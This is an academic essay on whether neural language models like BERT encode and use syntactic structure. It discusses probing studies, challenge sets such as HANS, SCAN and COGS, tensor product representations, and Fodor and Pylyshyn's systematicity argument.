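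There is also evidence beyond the structural probe that BERT's vectors fit a parse tree. In a study cited by Soulos and colleagues, Jawahar and coauthors applied tensor product decomposition to the vector BERT produces for a whole sentence, and found that tree positions approximated it better than positions counted from the left or the right. But a role scheme can be the best of a few candidates and still fit badly. In the SCAN network, the best hand-chosen scheme had less than half the substitution accuracy of the roles that ROLE learned.

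The fit also has to hold for the test sentences. Probes' average scores come mostly from sentences where related words are close together, but challenge sets are designed to separate them. Suppose a probe finds the right subject in newspaper text but picks "manager" in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors". The model's error on that sentence would be poor evidence that it encodes the correct structure without using it, because its vectors might not encode that structure there. To rule this out, researchers would have to probe the fine-tuned model on the HANS sentences it gets wrong.

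The vectors may also fit a different structure that resembles S on most inputs. The SCAN network divides a command at "and" or "after" and records positions within each part. Someone who thought it encoded the full tree might see it fail on a three-part command and conclude that it doesn't use what it encodes, even though the failure could be predicted from its actual encoding.

### Why a model that uses structure can still fail

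The argument depends mostly on the premise that a model using S would pass T. One problem with this premise is that a model can use S in one task and not in another, as BERT may do with relative clause boundaries. A failure on HANS could therefore show at most that a model does not use S to judge entailment.

A model may also use S for the very task in question, but give more weight to a heuristic. Suppose that a model adds up the evidence for entailment and converts the total a into a probability with σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Shared words contribute 4, and a mismatch in who did what contributes −3. These are invented numbers, but they show what accuracy can hide:

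| Pair | Total | Probability of entailment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, same roles | 4 | 0.98 | Entailment |
| Same words, subject and object swapped | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0.73 | Entailment |
| Swapped, after training changes −3 to −5 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0.27 | Non-entailment |

Before the extra training, this model gets every swapped pair wrong, although the structure lowers its confidence by 25 points. After a modest change in one weight, it gets every swapped pair right. So the jump in accuracy that Min and colleagues produced by adding 405 pairs does not show that BERT had previously ignored structure.

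Building structure into a model does not guarantee success either. Min and colleagues list HANS scores for a version of HUBERT, which adds a layer of tensor product representations to BERT. It rejected 70 percent of the invalid overlap hypotheses, but only 4 percent of the invalid subsequences and 11 percent of the invalid constituents. Another model they list, which uses a pretrained parser, rejected 7 to 13 percent of the invalid hypotheses in each group. Like SPINN, these models had help with structure, but their training on entailment did little to make them rely on it.

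A model may also use S only up to some limit, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to do with nested clauses. A model that fails on six levels of nesting may still use S correctly on one or two.

### What else the test measures

A low score may reflect something other than a failure to use structure. For example, to pass the HANS examples with "unless", a model has to know what "unless" implies as well as which clause it introduces. COGS has a similar problem because it counts an output as correct only if the whole logical formula matches, so an error unrelated to structure can also lower the score.

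The words and the answer format are unlikely to have caused BERT's errors on HANS, because BERT is highly accurate on the valid pairs in HANS, which have similar vocabulary and constructions. But the overlap heuristic alone gives the right answer on the valid pairs, so BERT's accuracy on them does not show that it parsed the sentences correctly.

A better approach is to score only the part of the output that depends on S, as McCoy, Frank and Linzen did with the first word of each question. In COGS, scoring only the term for the subject would show whether a network's interpretation of "The cake on the table burned" has the cake or the table burning.

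### From passing a test to using the structure

The reverse inference, from passing T to using S, instead requires the premise that a model without S would fail T. This premise is often false. For example, a positional rule could also produce GPT-5's answers about nested clauses.

How informative a result is depends on how often models with and without S pass the test. Suppose that half of a group of models use S. Of these, 70 percent pass a demanding test, and the rest fail for other reasons. Only 5 percent of the models that don't use S pass. The probability that a model uses S is then

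after a pass: 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05) = 0.93

after a failure: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95) = 0.24

Passing an easier test that 60 percent of the models without S also pass would raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.54. A pass on a good challenge set can therefore be stronger evidence than a failure, but only if the designers have excluded the alternative rules, including ones they did not originally have in mind.

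### Four hypotheses and what each predicts

Neither a pass nor a failure is decisive alone, so the table compares what each explanation of a failure predicts for several kinds of test. The assumed heuristic is lexical overlap in every row except the last, where it is a rule about word order.

| Hypothesis | Probe for who did what | Challenge set | A few hundred added examples of one construction | Changing the encoded structure |
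|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure absent | No better than a control | Fails where the heuristic misleads | Little gain on other constructions | No predictable effect |
| Present but unused | Succeeds | Fails where the heuristic misleads | Large gain that spreads to other constructions | No effect until after the added training |
| Used but outweighed | Succeeds | Fails where the heuristic misleads | Large gain that spreads to other constructions | Probabilities shift as predicted, though the label may not change |
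| Positional instead of hierarchical | Succeeds only where position reveals the answer | Fails where word order misleads | Gains where word order gives the right answer, losses elsewhere | Changing position affects the output, but changing only the place in the tree does not |

Unused structure and outweighed structure differ only in the last column, so researchers cannot distinguish them with probes, challenge sets or added examples.

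BERT makes errors when subjects and objects are swapped, but two findings are evidence that it still represents syntactic structure. Probes can recover this structure from BERT, and training on a few hundred swapped pairs also improves its performance on other kinds of examples. A rule about noun order cannot explain all of those gains.

It is harder to tell whether BERT ignored the structure it encoded or used it but gave more weight to other cues. Many of the 100 copies trained without added examples rejected some swapped hypotheses, so structure or word order, and not only shared words, affected their answers. If a copy accepts every swap, accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations. A researcher could reverse the encoded subject and object in that copy. If the probability of entailment then changes in the predicted direction, the copy uses the structure but gives it too little weight.

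The results for passives fit a different row of the table. Neither chance variation in fine-tuning nor added passives made BERT reject the invalid ones. After training with 405 swapped pairs, BERT rejected 29 percent of the invalid passives but also began to reject a third of the valid ones, so its average accuracy was 48 percent, no better than guessing. These results are consistent with BERT lacking the relevant structure before the added training, and perhaps using a rule based partly on word position afterward. A probe could test this on sentences like "The senators were helped by the managers". If the probe labeled the senators as the helpers, BERT's vectors would reflect word order in these sentences rather than who did what.

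### Systematicity as an argument for symbols

Philosophers were debating what such failures imply long before BERT. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks could not explain human thought unless they implemented what they called a Classical system. By definition, such a system's representations have parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they combine. Its processes respond to this structure, so one operation can apply to every representation of the same form.

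Their simplest example is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A Classical machine can have a single rule that writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. In the network they describe, one node stands for "A and B" and another for "A", and activity spreads from the first to the second. No part of the "A and B" node stands for A, even though its label contains the letter. The network would behave the same without the labels.

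Fodor and Pylyshyn state that a system is not Classical if it has symbolic expressions but its operation does not depend on their structure. By that standard, even a perfect fit to a symbolic structure would not make a model Classical unless the model's operation depended on that structure.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence for Classical structure in the mind is systematicity, the fact that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John". If people learned sentences from a phrase book, this would be a coincidence, since they could memorize one entry without the other. It would be expected if people build both sentences from the same parts by the same rules.

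Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be systematic, but object that nothing about networks requires it to be. A network could infer that John went to the store from sentences about John and one or three others going there, but not from a sentence about John and two others. They argue that no mind has gaps like this.

Trained networks do have them, as one of Lake and Baroni's SCAN networks did with "turn left". HANS also tests Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example, inferring one part of a conjunction from the whole. Min and colleagues' results for BERT show how often it accepted such inferences, in percent:

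| What "and" joins | Example | No added pairs | 1,215 swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | The lawyer danced, and the judge supported the doctors. → The lawyer danced. | 100 | 99 |
| Subjects | The actor and the professor shouted. → The professor shouted. | 98 | 86 |
| Objects | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. → The secretaries saw the actors. | 83 | 66 |

The scores without added pairs are weak evidence about logic, since the overlap heuristic would also accept all these hypotheses. But adding the swapped pairs, which have nothing to do with "and", made BERT reject many valid inferences about objects and almost none about clauses. This difference would be surprising if BERT handled all three kinds of inference with a single operation on conjunctions. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that inferences of the same logical type can differ in difficulty, but these sentences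 are all short.

Fodor and Pylyshyn describe systematicity as a property of syntax, not vocabulary, because people learn most words independently of one another. By that standard, the failures on "jump" in SCAN matter little to their argument.

The modified subjects in COGS are closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which subjects and objects allow different kinds of noun phrase. Networks trained on the original COGS examples did treat the two positions differently, though more varied training examples greatly reduced the problem.

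### Whether parts of a vector can cause anything

*Connectionism and the language of thought* describes Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique as a dilemma for supporters of networks. A network that only links unstructured representations can explain little of thought, while one whose representations have structure merely implements a Classical system and adds nothing at the level of psychology.

Smolensky uses tensor product representations to describe a single mental representation at two levels. At the lower level, it is a pattern of activity over many units. At the higher level, the same pattern is a symbolic structure made of fillers and roles.

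A small example shows why people disagreed about whether this answers the critique. Let the subject role be (1, 1), the object role (1, −1), "doctor" (1, 2) and "lawyer" (2, 1). Leaving out the verb, the encoding of a sentence in which the doctor is the subject and the lawyer the object is:

| Constituent | Vector |
|---|---|
| Doctor as subject | (1, 2, 1, 2) |
| Lawyer as object | (2, 1, −2, −1) |
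| Sum | (3, 3, −1, 1) |

The sum preserves who did what. Adding its first two numbers to its last two and halving the result gives (1, 2), so the subject is "doctor". Subtracting instead of adding gives (2, 1), so the object is "lawyer". Changing the signs of the last two numbers gives (3, 3, 1, −1), which makes "lawyer" the subject and "doctor" the object. The same sign change would swap the roles of any other pair of nouns, so a single arithmetic step responds to structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn require of a Classical process.

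In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) were not persuaded. In a Classical system, the constituents are present whenever the whole expression is, just as the word "John" is on the page whenever "John loves the girl" is. But the network contains only (3, 3, −1, 1), and no part of that vector is the doctor's (1, 2, 1, 2). A researcher can calculate the doctor's contribution, but Fodor and McLaughlin argue that a constituent that is not actually there cannot cause anything. They also object that showing a network can be systematic does not explain why minds have to be.

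Smolensky answered that an explanation can mention more than causes. The activity of the units causes the result, and the symbolic structure explains why that result is right for every noun. A list of the individual numbers would not explain this. Guarini defends a similar position in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, arguing that tensor products can account for systematicity without implementing a Classical system.

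Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, also rejected the revised account. According to the blog post *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, Smolensky recalled that the exchange ended with neither side convinced. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the proposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, do not refute their conclusion.

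McCoy and colleagues, and later Soulos and colleagues, found that ordinary recurrent networks learn encodings like Smolensky's vectors. Before these experiments, critics could doubt that a network would ever learn anything like them, because Smolensky had designed them by hand.

Soulos and colleagues replaced single constituents in the SCAN network, and whether this refutes the causal objection depends on what counts as a cause. If a constituent is a cause when replacing it changes the output in a predictable way, then the network's constituents are causes. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the researchers changed the numbers in the vector, and that these numbers, not the constituents, caused the output to change. Another replacement experiment would not settle this, because both sides would expect the same outputs. The experimental sense of cause is enough for deciding whether a model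 uses structure. It is not enough for deciding whether the model is Classical in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense, which also requires the constituents to be present as parts.

The experiments support the critics' view that networks don't have to be systematic. The digit networks encoded different information depending on their task, and copies of BERT with the same pretrained weights performed very differently on sentences with swapped nouns. The design of these networks permits systematic behavior, but training determines whether it occurs.

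The critics also assume that human thought is systematic. According to *Systematicity redux* (2009), some opponents tried to meet the challenge, some denied that thought is systematic, and others said they did not understand the claim. The paper defends both the claim and the challenge. Human errors on garden-path sentences do not refute the claim, because someone who misreads a difficult sentence may still understand "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John" equally well.

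### A network trained to be systematic

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small artificial languages instead of one. In each language, the network saw a few made-up instructions paired with sequences of colored circles, and had to work out the sequences for new combinations. Word meanings and rules changed from one language to the next, so the network could not succeed by memorizing them.

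On new languages of this kind, the network answered correctly about four fifths of the time, roughly as often as people did. A similar procedure nearly eliminated errors on the lexical tests in SCAN and COGS, including the "jump" commands that earlier networks had failed on. These results are strong evidence against the view that an ordinary network cannot behave systematically unless its designers build symbols into it.

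One objection is that the network had practiced the skill it was tested on. Lake and Baroni generated its training languages from explicit grammars, so rules for combining parts shaped every example. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the result shows only that a network can learn to be systematic, which they never denied. A defender of the network could reply that people also practice combining words for years, and that how someone acquired a skill does not determine whether they have it.

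The network's failures are a more serious problem. It got every example wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three structural cases in COGS, the tests that depend most on how phrases combine. It had learned to treat new words like familiar ones, but did not extend this to longer outputs or to phrases in new positions. As with the COGS networks, training on more varied structures might help, but success would again depend on what the training included.

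The results also don't show how the network works internally. If it stores the examples as fillers and roles and applies general operations to them, a Classicist could say that it implements a Classical system. If it uses many separate rules for common patterns, its systematic behavior covers only those patterns. Replacing individual constituents, as Soulos and colleagues did, would help decide between these possibilities.

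### How much a failure counts against symbols

Someone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard can take these failures as evidence that the networks do not use symbols. A system with a general rule for "and" or for subjects would apply it everywhere, so a gap with no apparent cause suggests that the system has no such rule. This reading best explains the odd errors on "turn left". It is less convincing for the SCAN network that Soulos and colleagues studied, because a system can have symbols and still have too few positions to put them in.

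Another reading is that the vectors encode structure implicitly and that models use it only partly. This fits the evidence that BERT uses clause boundaries for some predictions, and that transformers can contain one component that follows a hierarchical rule and another that follows a linear one. But almost any result is compatible with partial use. To make the claim testable, researchers have to specify the task and the construction, and predict what will happen when they change the encoded structure.

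A third view treats "symbolic" as a matter of degree, or as one useful level of description. Substitution accuracy already measures fit on a scale. Language is also not perfectly regular. Soulos and colleagues note that "inoffensive" means "not offensive" while "inflammable" means "flammable", and Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that "kicked the bucket" is an exception to the rule that words contribute the same meaning everywhere. A model of English that followed only strict combining rules would get such cases wrong.

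If every approximate fit counted as symbolic to some degree, the term would exclude very little. A symbolic description is most useful when it predicts behavior beyond the data used to fit it. The roles in the SCAN network meet this standard for replacements within familiar kinds of commands. The parse tree has met it for some of BERT's predictions about verbs, but not yet for BERT's judgments about who saw whom.
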